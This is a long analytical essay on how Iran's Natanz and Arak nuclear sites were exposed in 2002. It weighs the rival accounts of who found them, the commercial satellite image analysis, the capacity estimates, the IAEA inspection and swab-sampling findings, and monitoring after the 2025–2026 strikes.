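Ahy's account is more valuable than most because he is named and claimed to know about the offer from the side that received it. But he was also a political rival of the MEK, which had fought the Shah, and his version denied the group credit for its best-known achievement while portraying his own side as too patriotic to accept the same offer. An Israeli diplomat told Bruck only that "the M.E.K. is useful."

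ElBaradei is the most senior person to name Israel as the source. *Our Men In Iran?*, Hersh's 2012 New Yorker article, reports that ElBaradei said he had been told the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, supplied the information. ElBaradei was in a position to hear such things from governments, but his account is secondhand, and Hersh does not say who told him. Hersh also writes that the exiles revealed Iran had begun enriching uranium at the site, but they had announced a fuel plant that was still under construction.

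Israeli officials have claimed the discovery for themselves, with three different dates:

- **1996:** Ronen Bergman, an Israeli journalist, gives this year in *The Secret War with Iran*, according to The New York Sun's *Israel Waging ‘Secret War With Iran’*. Two operatives posing as tourists carried soil away in their shoes, and it showed some radiation.
- **2000:** Yossi Melman and Dan Raviv give this year in a 2025 article for ProPublica, based on interviews with ten present and former intelligence officials who remained anonymous. They write that the Mossad tipped off a dissident group, which went public two years later.
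- **2001:** Melman and Meir Javedanfar wrote in an earlier book that "very senior" Israeli intelligence officials had told them in late 2006 that Israel knew a full year before the press conference. It had kept quiet to protect its sources.

"Knowing about Natanz" could mean hearing that Iran had picked the site, seeing the excavation or learning what the halls were for, and a service might have done these in different years. Still, a five-year gap between the accounts' dates suggests that the officials were speaking from memory. Melman was an author of two of the accounts, and the shoes appear in both Bergman's version and ProPublica's, so the three probably rely on some of the same Mossad veterans.

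The soil samples are weak evidence for an early discovery. Ordinary soil contains small amounts of natural uranium and other radioactive elements, so "some radiation" would prove little. No enrichment plant was running at Natanz even in February 2003, so soil from 1996 could not have carried traces of enrichment done there. ProPublica's sources said that tests "eventually" revealed enrichment above the level for reactor fuel. That result must come from a later period, so it cannot explain how the Mossad first recognized the site.

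The exiles' announcement also doesn't match what the Mossad supposedly knew. ProPublica describes the discovery of a secret enrichment plant, but the exiles called it a fuel factory. The Mossad may have passed on only the location, or the group may have garbled the message. The two-year gap is harder to explain if the tip came in 2000, because the MEK was eager for publicity and had little reason to hold back such a story. The Mossad may have found the site in 2000 and told the exiles much later.

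In 2011 The Christian Science Monitor wrote that it was "widely believed" that Israeli intelligence had passed the evidence to the MEK. It didn't name anyone who believed this or explain why they did. An Israeli role is plausible, given Ahy's partial confirmation and ElBaradei's statement, but none of these accounts includes a document or a named person who says he gave the information to the MEK or received it on the group's behalf.

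In a 2004 speech that Kerr quotes, Hassan Rouhani, then Iran's chief nuclear negotiator, attributed the exposure of Natanz to several sources. He said that MEK members had come and gone in the area, taken pictures close to the site and got information from people by telephone. He also said that one or two employees of Iran's atomic energy organization had spied for other countries and photographed the digging and later construction, and that the West had used satellites.

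Rouhani's account is a reason to doubt that the exiles got everything from one foreign service. He described the MEK as gathering information itself, although Tehran would have found it convenient to present the group as a mouthpiece for foreign spies. He was probably relying on what Iranian security officials had told him, and they may have been guessing. The exiles could have received a tip about the location and then sent people to look, which would also fit the August speech's precise local details and vague technical ones.

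### Whether an image or a purchase came first

Even if Hibbs was right that US analysts suspected Natanz by the end of 2001, that doesn't show that a satellite found it. He listed reconnaissance images first and described the purchasing information as support, but he was giving the grounds for a suspicion and may not have listed them in the order they were acquired. Lewis's version begins with the knowledge that Iran had a centrifuge program, which would make the images a follow-up.

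Analysts may have noticed two large pits in the desert in pictures taken for some other purpose, and only then asked what Iran had been buying. That would count as discovery by satellite. Or an intercepted order or one of the spies Rouhani mentioned may have given them the name Natanz, and a satellite then confirmed it. An intermediate possibility is that purchases showed Iran needed a large centrifuge hall somewhere, and analysts searched the country's new construction sites until they found a candidate. The discovery would then owe much to the images, since the purchases would have pointed to the plant's existence but not its location.

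Lewis joked in 2006 that his readers' grandchildren would know for sure once the files were declassified. The most useful file would be the first US request to photograph the site by satellite, along with any explanation of why analysts wanted the images. If that request cited a purchase record or an informant, analysts were using the satellite to check a lead. If the earliest record of Natanz was an imagery analyst's note about unexplained digging, and no tip had prompted it, analysts discovered the site in satellite images. None of the published accounts of American or Israeli foreknowledge cites either document.

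## The case that independent analysts made the finding

Albright and Hinderstein (2002), of the Institute, wrote in *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities* that they had located Natanz and Arak using information the exile group released in August. Others have given them more credit. CNN's *Experts Believe Iran May Be Developing Nuclear Capabilities* (2002) reported that David Albright's group "first identified the photos." Lawrence (2020), in *Heralds of global transparency*, treats the episode as an early and formative case of a private group using commercial images to identify a nuclear facility in public. The analysts have a good claim to having confirmed the site, but it is less clear how much of the identification was their own work.

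### The search of the archive

The exile group had placed the site on the old Kashan–Natanz road, 40 kilometers southeast of Kashan. Albright and Hinderstein (2003), in *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz*, called this "crude geographical information." The National Council of Resistance of Iran's December update was no more precise, putting Natanz about 100 miles north of Isfahan. If the August directions were right to within 10 kilometers each way, the analysts had to search 400 square kilometers, somewhat more than one QuickBird scene. That was much more than the smallest area a customer could order, but only about 1/4,000 of Iran, and the analysts could search along the road.

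They searched the archive of DigitalGlobe, QuickBird's owner, and found a picture of Natanz taken on 16 September 2002, 33 days after the exiles' press conference. They were lucky to find it, because QuickBird had been in orbit for less than a year and, as Rothe and Shim write in *Sensing the ground* (2018), image archives are so fragmented that a buyer is very unlikely to find the particular picture needed. The rival satellite Ikonos photographed Natanz on 20 September, according to Space Imaging's *Satellite Images of Iran Nuclear Facilities* (2004).

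Two companies photographed the same stretch of desert in one week, which suggests that customers had ordered at least one of the pictures. The obvious candidates are the IAEA staff who were checking Natanz against commercial images, governments, and news organizations. But neither company named a buyer, and DigitalGlobe was photographing large areas at the time to fill its archive, so the timing may have been a coincidence.

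Space Imaging's archive also held a picture of Arak, one of the two secret sites, taken on 18 August 2001, almost exactly a year before the exiles named it at their press conference. No public discovery followed, and the company released the picture in 2004 as the "before" half of a comparison. Its Ikonos satellite may have photographed Arak by chance, or a government with its own lead may have ordered the picture, since Hibbs's sources said US analysts had begun to suspect both sites by about the end of 2001.

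### Publication and the official reactions

The Institute published its report on 12 December 2002, and CNN ran the story the same day. Albright and his colleague Corey Hinderstein wrote that CNN had confirmed their information, which it did by asking the US government. In *U.S. has photos of secret Iran nuclear sites*, Ensor (2002) attributed the main claim to "senior U.S. officials." The headline credited Washington with pictures that any customer could buy. Ensor also wrote that the photographs and the experts' conclusions were the first evidence to support what Iranian dissidents had long alleged.

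In August the State Department had refused to discuss the exiles' accusations, but on 13 December its spokesman, Richard Boucher, talked about the site at length. The State Department's *Briefing by Spokesperson Richard Boucher on Developments in Iran’s Nuclear Program (Excerpts)* (2002) records him describing the commercial images to reporters as showing a service road, several small structures and perhaps three large ones below ground level, some of them already partly covered with earth. He could do this without revealing anything about American satellites. He also said that the United States had discussed both sites with the IAEA and allies, though he did not say when.

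Boucher went well beyond the Institute's conclusions. He said that Iran "has been caught constructing a secret underground site" and that the U.S. government had concluded Iran was working toward a nuclear weapons capability. He argued that Iran had no economic reason to make its own fuel, because the natural gas it burned off each year contained more energy than its planned reactors would produce. Albright and Hinderstein had written that both plants could serve either a civil or a weapons program. Hinderstein told CNN she did not think the program had passed "the point of no return."

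They also disagreed about why Iran had buried the halls. Boucher took the burial as a sign that Iran had probably never intended to declare them. In March 2003 Albright and Hinderstein wrote that the most likely reason was protection from air attack, and pointed to a vehicle entrance whose shape seemed designed to stop a direct hit on the plant. A declared plant may need that protection as much as a secret one. Israel and the United States both bombed Natanz in June 2025, more than 22 years after Iran had declared it. The burial was therefore weaker evidence of concealment than Iran's silence about the site.

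Iranian officials did not deny that the sites existed. The foreign ministry spokesman, Hamid Reza Assefi, said that the IAEA had "regularly and frequently" inspected Iran's facilities, but the agency was still waiting to make its first visit to these two. Iran's UN ambassador, Javad Zarif, said he had not seen the photographs but that any nuclear facility in them belonged to a peaceful program. By early January, Iran had acknowledged that it was developing both sites for nuclear work, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA to Visit Two 'Secret' Nuclear Sites in Iran*.

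The Acronym Institute's *US Alleges Clandestine Nuclear Activity in Iran* (2003) quotes Foreign Minister Kamal Kharrazi's defense on 14 January 2003 that "there is no possibility of concealing such centres." Kharrazi was right that a site of that size can't be hidden from satellites, but it can be visible and still remain secret. The 2001 picture of Arak had sat in a company's archive without exposing anything.

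On 9 February, twelve days before ElBaradei arrived, President Mohammad Khatami announced on state television that Iran was mining uranium and had prepared processing facilities in Isfahan and Kashan. The exiles had used the city of Kashan as their landmark for Natanz.

### How the analysts read the two sites

The Institute was much surer about Arak than about Natanz, and its December report gave a different basis for each judgment.

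| | Arak | Natanz |
|---|---|---|
| Main process equipment | Tall towers in the open | Centrifuges inside closed halls |
| Comparison the Institute offered | Heavy water plants in Pakistan and elsewhere | None |
| Stated basis | "Photo interpretation" | The image and "other sources" |
| Judgment | "Appears to be a heavy water plant" | "Possibly has a uranium enrichment plant" |

A heavy water plant can be recognized by its tall process towers, which the exiles had described at Arak. These towers stand outdoors and cast long shadows, and an analyst can compare their layout with that of plants whose purpose is already publicly known. Hinderstein did this on CNN, where she said Arak was very similar to heavy water plants in Pakistan and pointed to a "Z-shaped structure" as the important part. The Institute referred readers to satellite and ground photographs of other heavy water plants so they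 could make the comparison themselves.

The identification did not show what the heavy water was for. Albright and Hinderstein looked for a reactor that would use it, finished or under construction, but found none. GlobalSecurity.org, another private group, compared the Ikonos images of 2001 and 2004 and saw newly prepared ground that it thought might be the future site of such a reactor.

Natanz was harder to identify because everything that would have distinguished it was indoors or not yet installed. Large halls in a pit, with a fence and warehouses around them, could also have been an arsenal or a missile factory. Analysts could rule those out largely because the exiles had said the site was nuclear. Iran had also told the IAEA's General Conference in September that it planned fuel cycle facilities, and some years earlier a senior Iranian official had told the Institute that the country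 wanted a complete fuel cycle. Together, these statements left only a few kinds of plant to consider.

Albright and Hinderstein did not say in December which features suggested that the site was not a fuel factory. Size was probably one of them, since a factory making the 20 tonnes of fuel that a large reactor uses each year would hardly need two buried halls of about three hectares each.

Albright and Hinderstein said that the "nature of the buildings" pointed to centrifuges, but gave no details. One way to tell a centrifuge plant from a gaseous diffusion plant is by its electricity use. At the capacity the Institute later estimated for Natanz, diffusion would draw about 71 megawatts continuously, and modern centrifuges about 1.4 megawatts. A diffusion plant would therefore have needed heavy power lines and a lot of cooling equipment, and Albright and Hinderstein described neither at Natanz.

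Albright and Hinderstein's March 2003 report is far more specific about the buildings above ground. Inside a fenced enclosure they saw six large white-roofed buildings with no exhausts or skylights except near the entrances. Each had an entrance in a bulge on one side, two looked like copies of each other, and each pair had a separate air-conditioning system. They identified the group as a centrifuge assembly facility and pilot plant, but assigned no function to many of the smaller buildings. They published the report three weeks after ElBaradei's visit and drew on what the IAEA had said about it, so their labels cannot show how much they would have worked out from the images alone.

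The main weakness in the Institute's claim to have identified the plant is its "other sources", which it has not named. They could have been people who followed Iran's purchases of centrifuge parts, staff at the IAEA or officials in Washington. CNN reported that US intelligence officials thought Natanz was an enrichment plant and that outside experts agreed. If the Institute had learned this from some of the same officials, viewers had no way of knowing that they were hearing the same judgment twice.

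The Institute also quickly became less cautious. Its report of 12 December said that Natanz "possibly" had an enrichment plant. In CNN's *Is Iran Getting Ready to Build Nuclear Weapons?* (2002), broadcast the next morning, Hinderstein said that it "appears to be a uranium enrichment plant, possibly centrifuges." The word "possibly" now applied only to the type of machine. She may have been speaking more loosely on television than in writing. Iran's declaration in February showed that the judgment was correct, but the analysts had published no new evidence overnight.

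### Estimating capacity from floor area

In March 2003 Albright and Hinderstein estimated how much uranium the finished plant could enrich. They measured each of the two main underground halls at about 190 by 170 meters, or roughly 32,000 square meters, and rounded the combined area to 60,000. A centrifuge needs about one square meter of floor on average, so they estimated that the halls could hold about 50,000 machines, with a sixth of the area left for passages and other equipment. At up to 5 SWU per machine per year, the plant's capacity would be as much as 250,000 SWU per year.

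The table shows this alongside the two needs they compared it with. It also shows what the centrifuges Iran had installed underground by June 2025 would produce at 5 SWU a year each.

| Plant or purpose | SWU per year | Share of the 2003 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb material for three weapons a year | 10,000 | 4% |
| 18,400 centrifuges at 5 SWU each | 92,000 | 37% |
| Natanz with 50,000 centrifuges at 5 SWU each | 250,000 | 100% |
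| Fuel for 6,000 megawatts of reactors | 600,000 | 240% |

Iran had announced a goal of 6,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity over the following 20 years. Natanz could have supplied about two-fifths of the fuel for that capacity, and Iran was planning to buy fuel for Bushehr from Russia. Albright and Hinderstein acknowledged that the plant was far larger than a weapons program needed, and that its size supported Iran's account of its purpose.

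The plant's size was not very reassuring, though. Iran could have used 4 percent of the capacity to make bomb material and the rest to make reactor fuel. The analysts also noted that a country able to build 50,000 centrifuges could build a few thousand more for a small secret plant elsewhere. They wrote that the IAEA would need far wider inspection rights than Iran had granted in order to detect such a plant.

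Some of these figures are less certain than they look. Making three weapons from 10,000 SWU allows about 3,300 SWU for each, but Holdren's figure for an implosion weapon is closer to 5,000, which would allow only two. Albright and Hinderstein also wrote that a secret plant of 10,000 SWU would take "several thousand machines." At 5 SWU each, it would take only 2,000, so they were apparently allowing for machines with lower output. If the real output was 2.5 SWU per machine, Natanz would have produced 125,000 SWU a year, less than Holdren's figure for a single large reactor.

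Satellites cannot measure a centrifuge's output, so the analysts had to get that number elsewhere. They could measure floor area, but the Institute later changed its figures. Brannan and Albright (2006), in *New Activities at the Esfahan and Natanz Nuclear Sites in Iran*, gave each hall as about 160 by 170 meters, or 2.7 hectares, down from the Institute's first figure of 3.2 hectares. The smaller area would reduce the estimate by some 8,000 machines. In December 2002, the exile group had put each hall at about 2.5 hectares, which is closer to the 2006 measurement than the Institute's first figure was.

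The estimate of 50,000 machines, based on the halls' floor area, agreed well with Iran's plans for the main plant but was a poor guide to how quickly Iran would carry them out. News reports in early 2003 put the figure at only 5,000 centrifuges. Albright and Hinderstein took this for an interim goal and thought Iran might produce significant quantities of enriched uranium as soon as 2004. In April 2006 the underground halls still had no centrifuges running, partly because Iran had suspended its enrichment work until that January. Albright and Faragasso report in *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes* that by June 2025 Iran had installed more than 18,400 centrifuges underground, little more than a third of the estimate, and about 700 in the pilot plant.

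### The halls disappear under earth

Lewis calls the building method at Natanz "cut-and-cover." Satellites can see the work while the pit is open, but not after builders cover it. The pictures that the Institute and Space Imaging released show how soon the builders at Natanz did so.

| Date of image | State of the underground halls |
|---|---|
| September 2002 | Earth over both main halls, trucks and rollers spreading a gray layer on top, a smaller support building still open |
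| February 2003 | What look like concrete slabs on top of the gray layer |
| June 2003 | Earth going over the slabs |
| February 2004 | Halls completely buried, with one small tunnel entrance visible |
| January 2006 | Halls, tunnels and other underground structures all under earth |

Brannan and Albright wrote that the roofs were reportedly 8 meters below the surface, in a pit that had once been almost 25 meters deep. The exiles had given the same 8-meter figure in December 2002. The match may confirm their information, but Brannan and Albright did not say who had reported the figure, and it could have come from the exiles.

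An analyst who first looked at Natanz in 2004 would have seen a fenced compound of ordinary-looking buildings beside a large area of disturbed ground. Construction above ground continued after the halls were no longer visible. The Los Angeles Times' *Satellite Photo Shows Activity at Iran Nuclear Plant* reported that an image from 2 January 2006 showed seven buildings under construction that had appeared within the previous year.

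The March 2003 report dates its second image to 7 February 2002, a misprint for 2003. The same report describes progress "between September 2002 and February 2003," and Brannan and Albright date the picture to February 2003. The later date also explains why the support building has a roof in this image but not in the one from September 2002. A reader who trusted the misprint would think that a commercial satellite had photographed the halls six months before the exiles spoke.

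The Institute's reading of the September image changed as well. In 2003 Albright and Hinderstein pointed to the halls' very thick walls and thought the roofs were still unfinished that February. Three years later Brannan and Albright saw earth already covering both halls in the September image. They also identified the support building as the place where uranium would enter and leave the centrifuges, whereas the earlier report said only that it would provide services. By then they had a series of images to compare, and much more about the plant was public.

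Because the enrichment halls were underground, outsiders could still learn only a limited amount about them in 2025. After the first Israeli strike on 13 June, the Institute reported that the pilot plant and the site's electrical equipment had been destroyed. A picture from the next day showed two or three small craters above the underground halls, and the Institute concluded that the attack had probably done substantially more damage below ground than it had first thought. The craters showed where the weapons had entered, but even Israeli officials were unsure how well the weapons had worked.

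### Whether the Institute was independent of the government

Sean Aday and Steven Livingston made the strongest academic claim for the analysts in *NGOs as intelligence agencies*, a 2009 article in Geoforum. *A fragile transparency* (Witjes and Olbrich, 2017) summarizes their argument as being that satellite images served to pressure the Bush administration into admitting it knew of an Iranian nuclear program in 2002. Aday and Livingston concluded that the technology was shifting political power from states to non-governmental organizations.

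The contrast between the State Department's refusal to comment in August and Boucher's long answer in December supports this case, as does his acknowledgment that the United States had already discussed both sites with other governments. Iran also does not seem to have been a top priority for the administration that week. When a reporter asked whether Secretary of State Colin Powell had raised Iran with his Russian counterpart the day before, Boucher remembered discussion of Iraq and North Korea but not of Iran.

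"Pressure" may still be the wrong word, because senior officials were already telling CNN on 12 December that Iran was building large nuclear facilities, and Boucher used the pictures to argue against all nuclear cooperation with Tehran. Müller (2023), in *Satellites and the Changing Politics of Transparency in World Politics*, describes how a government can welcome disclosures by outsiders and in effect let them do part of the work of justifying its policy. Müller's cases are China's missile silos and Russia's war against Ukraine, but the description fits Natanz at least as well as the idea of a reluctant administration does. The two accounts are compatible, since officials who did not want to reveal their own intelligence could have been glad that someone else published a picture.

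Müller also distinguishes between influencing public debate and changing what governments do. The Institute clearly influenced the debate, but its effect on policy is harder to find. The IAEA had been asking to visit both sites since September. Images from February and June 2003 show that Iran kept building. Russia's atomic energy minister, Alexander Rumyantsev, said on 15 December that there was no proof of any violation, and ten days later he announced in Tehran that work on the Bushehr reactor would speed up.

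Critics of non-governmental image analysis argue that it depends on the state even when officials supply no information. Olbrich (2019), in *Technological Expectations and Global Politics*, points out that the US government is by far the largest customer of the American satellite companies, and that its informal requests can strongly influence them. Before the war in Afghanistan in 2001, a US mapping agency bought exclusive rights to all available Ikonos imagery. The government could have tried something similar with Natanz, but there is no sign that it did.

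A 1997 law also bars American companies from selling images of Israel that are more detailed than those available from other commercial sources. A research group in Washington could therefore buy images of a nuclear site in Iran at the highest resolution on the market, but not images of one in Israel.

Rothe and Shim, who studied human rights and environmental groups, conclude that satellite activism reinforces rather than challenges the state's way of looking at the world. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a report on a Princeton University workshop, applies their idea of a "selective gaze" to nuclear monitoring. It describes a cycle in which a government's policy or a tip leads analysts to buy images, the media report their findings, and the coverage prompts calls for an investigation, which raises new questions. Natanz followed this pattern closely.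 The Institute had a tip, and it bought the pictures as part of a longer project on Iran, which President Bush had placed in his "axis of evil" in January 2002.

The workshop report also discusses Lawrence's criticism of a "clandestineness narrative," in which hiding something is enough to make it a threat. Boucher's remarks about burial are a good example. Albright and Hinderstein were more careful, noting that Iran did not yet have to admit inspectors to the sites. But they too called the facilities "secret" in their first sentence, and wrote that building them without IAEA supervision increased suspicions about Iran.

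Money can bias the analysts in another way. Olbrich notes that a group that has spent a couple of thousand dollars on an image has reason to publish before its rivals and to avoid reporting that it found nothing. Public examples of successful image analysis may therefore make the method look more reliable than it is.

Analysts have a reasonable answer to much of this. One told Witjes and Olbrich that without public information, decisions are "all left to the privileged decision-makers with access to classified information." The Princeton workshop report says that unfounded American and British claims about Iraq's weapons gave independent analysts another reason to do their work. Defense One's *Today, Everyone’s a Nuclear Spy* (2019) says that such groups have mostly improved American nonproliferation efforts, though they also create difficulties for a government that once had a near-monopoly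 on detailed images.

Outsiders could check the pictures of Natanz, unlike Tenet's assurances about US intelligence. Anyone could buy the September image, and GlobalSecurity.org did its own analysis with pictures from a different satellite. This answers the critics on the site's location and layout, but not on the confidential sources behind the identification, which no outsider could examine.

The Institute was also willing to publish conclusions that did not help Washington. Three months after Boucher said that Iran's civil program could not justify the two plants, Albright and Hinderstein wrote that the size of Natanz supported Iran's claim to be making reactor fuel.

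## What inspectors found that the images had not shown

ElBaradei reached Natanz on 21 February 2003 with two senior safeguards officials, five months after he had first asked Iran about the site. Iran acknowledged its enrichment program, declared the pilot plant and the large underground plant, and let him visit both.

The underground halls had drawn most of the attention in December, but the centrifuges were above ground, in one of the white-roofed buildings. Three weeks after the visit, Albright and Hinderstein reported that the IAEA officials had seen about 160 centrifuges in the pilot plant and components for another 1,000. None of the machines contained uranium.

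Albright and Hinderstein also described the 160 machines as "operating in a cascade," which is hard to reconcile with what the IAEA later reported. In February, Iran itself had counted casings, the outer shells of centrifuges, rather than working machines. According to the IAEA, Iran first fed uranium gas into a single centrifuge at Natanz on 25 June, began testing a ten-machine cascade on 19 August and was still finishing a cascade of 164 machines in October. The machines that ElBaradei saw were probably the beginnings of that cascade, and some may have been spinning without gas.

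Iranian officials said they had started the program in 1997, had worked from scientific publications and patents, and had tested their designs without nuclear material. IAEA centrifuge experts who visited in June did not believe this. They recognized the machines as an early European design and, the IAEA reported, judged that nobody could reach the level seen at Natanz from open literature and computer simulations without running uranium gas through the machines. A State Department official told the Arms Control Association that Iran's explanation was "extremely implausible."

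In August Iran changed its account. It now said it had launched the program in 1985, received centrifuge drawings through a foreign intermediary around 1987 and obtained about 2,000 components from abroad. It still denied testing a centrifuge with uranium.

### A workshop in Tehran

Suspicion about the testing centered on the Kalaye Electric Company's workshop in Tehran. The exiles had called the company (which they spelled Kala-Electric) a front for Natanz, and in February the IAEA asked about open-source reports that Iran might be enriching uranium at the workshop. Iranian officials admitted that the workshop had made centrifuge parts but said that no nuclear material had ever been involved.

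A state does not have to declare a workshop that only makes parts. Iran could therefore refuse a visit at first, and it argued that it would owe such visits, and any sampling, only under an Additional Protocol. It gave way over eight months:

- **March 2003:** Inspectors saw part of the workshop. Officials kept one building closed, saying that it was used for storage and that they had no keys.
- **May:** Inspectors saw the whole workshop but could not take samples.
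- **July:** Iran again refused to allow sampling.
- **9–12 August:** Inspectors took samples. They noticed that Iran had altered the premises considerably since the spring, which officials explained as the conversion of a storage site into a laboratory.
- **16 September:** The IAEA told Iran that the samples contained enriched uranium.
- **21 October:** Iran admitted in a letter that it had tested centrifuges with uranium at the workshop.
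- **30–31 October:** Iran showed inspectors the workshop's centrifuges, which it had said earlier that month were scrapped.

### How swab sampling works

Swab sampling relies on leaks too small for a plant's operator to worry about. When uranium hexafluoride escapes, it reacts with moisture in the air and forms a fine dust, with many grains only about a thousandth of a millimeter wide. The dust settles on walls, floors and equipment and is very hard to remove completely.

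Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and seal the cloths in bags. A laboratory then looks for particles that contain uranium and measures the isotopes in individual particles with a mass spectrometer, which separates atoms by weight. A particle with more than 0.7 percent uranium-235 comes from enriched material. The IAEA compares the results with the materials the state has declared.

Inspectors take baseline samples at a new plant before any uranium goes in, so that they can recognize later changes. They began doing this at the Natanz pilot plant in March 2003. The baseline samples should have contained no enriched uranium, but the laboratories found particles of highly enriched uranium, and later samples contained at least one more type. Samples from Kalaye Electric contained both high- and low-enriched particles, even though they were taken after the renovation and about eight months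 after Iran had dismantled the test equipment.

Particles of enriched uranium on a surface do not show who enriched the uranium or where. Iran said the particles had arrived on imported centrifuge components. The IAEA had already accepted a similar explanation as possible for depleted uranium found at other Iranian sites, after comparing the uranium with samples from the countries that had supplied some shielded containers. The highly enriched particles took longer to trace. In September 2005 the agency wrote that its results tended to support a foreign origin for most of them.

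The swabs showed that Iran's inventory could not account for all the material found on its equipment. This made Iran's claim that it had worked without uranium much harder to maintain, but it did not prove that Iran had made bomb material.

In March, inspectors also noticed that a small cylinder of uranium hexafluoride gas, which Iran had imported in 1991, held 1.9 kilograms less than declared. Iran blamed leaking valves and summer storage temperatures of up to 55 degrees Celsius. In October it admitted that it had used the missing gas to test centrifuges at Kalaye Electric between 1999 and 2002, and had enriched uranium to 1.2 percent. The engineer who had run the research until 2001 had no detailed technical reports, but he gave the inspectors his personal notebooks.

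### Why a satellite would have missed the workshop

According to Iran's August account, the workshop was the center of centrifuge work from 1997 to 2002, when Iran learned to make all the components and decided to build Natanz. But it was one of many workshops in a large city, and the IAEA reported nothing about its exterior that would have distinguished it from the others.

The quantities were also tiny. As a solid, 1.9 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride takes up little more space than the contents of a soft drink can. Electricity use would not have revealed the workshop either. Even a cascade of 164 machines, at 5 SWU a year each and 150 kilowatt-hours per SWU, draws only about 14 kilowatts, which lathes and other workshop tools could easily use. An analyst comparing images from March and August 2003 might have noticed some building work, but would have had no reason to connect it with uranium.

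The inspectors went there because they had a company name as a lead. Such leads were not always useful. In October 2003 the IAEA followed up open-source reports of enrichment at Kolahdouz, an industrial complex in western Tehran. Inspectors visited three locations and saw no enrichment work, but they took samples.

### The reactor at Arak

In December 2002, the Institute searched for a reactor that would use Arak's heavy water but found none, because construction had not begun. Iran later said that it had completed 90 percent of the reactor's design by the end of 2002, but it did not plan to start construction until 2004.

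Iran did not mention the design when it confirmed the heavy water plant in February 2003. Officials said that in the 1980s Iran had considered a power reactor fueled with natural uranium, in case enrichment failed. Since enrichment had succeeded, they said, Iran no longer needed heavy water and might not finish the plant. On 26 February, the IAEA sent written questions, asking in particular about plans for heavy water reactors.

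According to the IAEA, Iran first disclosed the IR-40, a planned research reactor with a thermal power of 40 megawatts, in a letter of 5 May 2003. Ten weeks earlier, Iran had accepted the stricter rule on reporting new facilities, and under the old rule it could have waited years longer.

According to figures Iran gave in August, the reactor needed 80 to 90 tonnes of heavy water to start and less than one tonne a year after that, while the plant was designed to produce 8 tonnes a year. At that rate, it would have taken ten or eleven years to fill the reactor. In October Iran confirmed that it had begun building a second production line of the same size, which would cut the time to five or six years.

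The reactor drawings that inspectors received in July raised questions that a satellite image of the empty site would not have. Iran said the reactor would make medical and industrial isotopes, which requires hot cells, heavily shielded rooms where operators handle radioactive material with remote manipulators. The drawings showed no hot cells, although open-source reports said that Iran had been trying to buy manipulators and leaded windows for them. Hot cells can also be used to separate plutonium from spent fuel. In October Iran acknowledged plans for two hot cells, and in November it acknowledged plans for another building with more.

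### The evidence for Iran's breaches

The IAEA's reports of June and November 2003 describe breaches going back to the 1980s. The table shows how the main ones became known.

| What Iran had not declared | What Iran said at first | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium imported in 1991 | Nothing | The supplier country confirmed the transfers after repeated IAEA inquiries |
| Centrifuge tests with uranium at Kalaye Electric | It had tested without nuclear material | A light cylinder, the experts' assessment and swabs, followed by Iran's admission |
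| Production of uranium tetrafluoride, a step toward centrifuge gas | It had done no such experiments | Samples of nuclear waste |
| Laser enrichment | It had done no enrichment work with lasers | Open-source reports about a site, inspectors' visits and questions, then Iran's admission |
| Separation of a small amount of plutonium, 1988–1992 | Nothing | Iran's letter of 21 October 2003 |

The published reports do not base any of these findings on satellite images. The sites made famous by the images contributed little to the legal case, because building them without announcing them had not been a breach. The uranium tests at Kalaye Electric made it a pilot-scale enrichment facility under the safeguards agreement, so Iran should have declared it.

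The images may have helped indirectly. They made it harder for Iran to deny that Natanz existed, and the February visit gave inspectors a chance to ask about the 1991 uranium and Kalaye Electric. But Iran had agreed to a visit before the Institute published its images, and the supplier confirmed the uranium transfers in response to the IAEA's own inquiries.

Iran argued that it had not needed to report the 1991 import because the shipment was below one "effective kilogram," a unit that weights nuclear material by its usefulness for weapons. For natural uranium, one effective kilogram is ten tonnes, and Iran had imported about 1.8 tonnes of uranium compounds. The IAEA replied that the threshold applied only to advance notice of an import, and that Iran still had to report the material itself.

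The November report also listed concealment as a separate failure. The IAEA wrote that it had so far found no evidence linking the undeclared activities to a weapons program but that, given Iran's record, it would need time before it could conclude that the country's nuclear program was exclusively peaceful. This was much more cautious than Boucher's statement eleven months earlier that Iran was working toward a nuclear weapons capability.

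The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors moved slowly. On 12 September 2003 it gave Iran until the end of October to correct its failures, and Iran sent its letter of admissions ten days before the deadline. The Board did not formally find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005. Gerami and Goldschmidt link that delay to the political divisions over the war in Iraq.

### Natanz and Isfahan since June 2025

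Iran has not let inspectors into Natanz since Israel and the United States bombed it in June 2025. The IAEA (2025) withdrew its inspectors from the country by the end of that month for safety reasons, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The agency has since followed events at the bombed sites through open sources and commercial satellite images, the same kind of evidence the Institute used in 2002.

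Satellite images show damage well. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes* used them, along with information from the IAEA and the Israeli military, to survey Natanz, Arak and other sites. The United States and Israel began another air campaign on 28 February 2026. Within days, images showed two strikes on access points to the underground plant at Natanz, according to Reuters' *Satellite imagery shows apparent attack on Iranian nuclear site, report says* (2026).

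Satellite images cannot account for Iran's enriched uranium. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) puts the stockpile at 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. As solid uranium hexafluoride, the stockpile would occupy about 130 liters, less than a bathtub holds, although an operator would divide it among many containers to prevent a chain reaction. Inspectors would normally verify such material every month by checking the containers and measuring their contents.

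Part of the stockpile was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* describes a picture from 20 November 2025 in which one entrance to the complex appears open, behind barriers that could stop a cruise missile. In early February 2026 the IAEA (2026) told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic around the entrance. The trucks could have been bringing in building materials or taking uranium out, and pictures of closed trucks cannot show which.

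In 2002, outsiders knew where the Natanz site was but had to work out what Iran was building there. The IAEA has the opposite problem with a second enrichment plant at Isfahan. It knows the plant's purpose because Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, but the bombing began the next day, when inspectors were due to visit. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying in November 2026 that it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats have said they believe it is in the tunnels.

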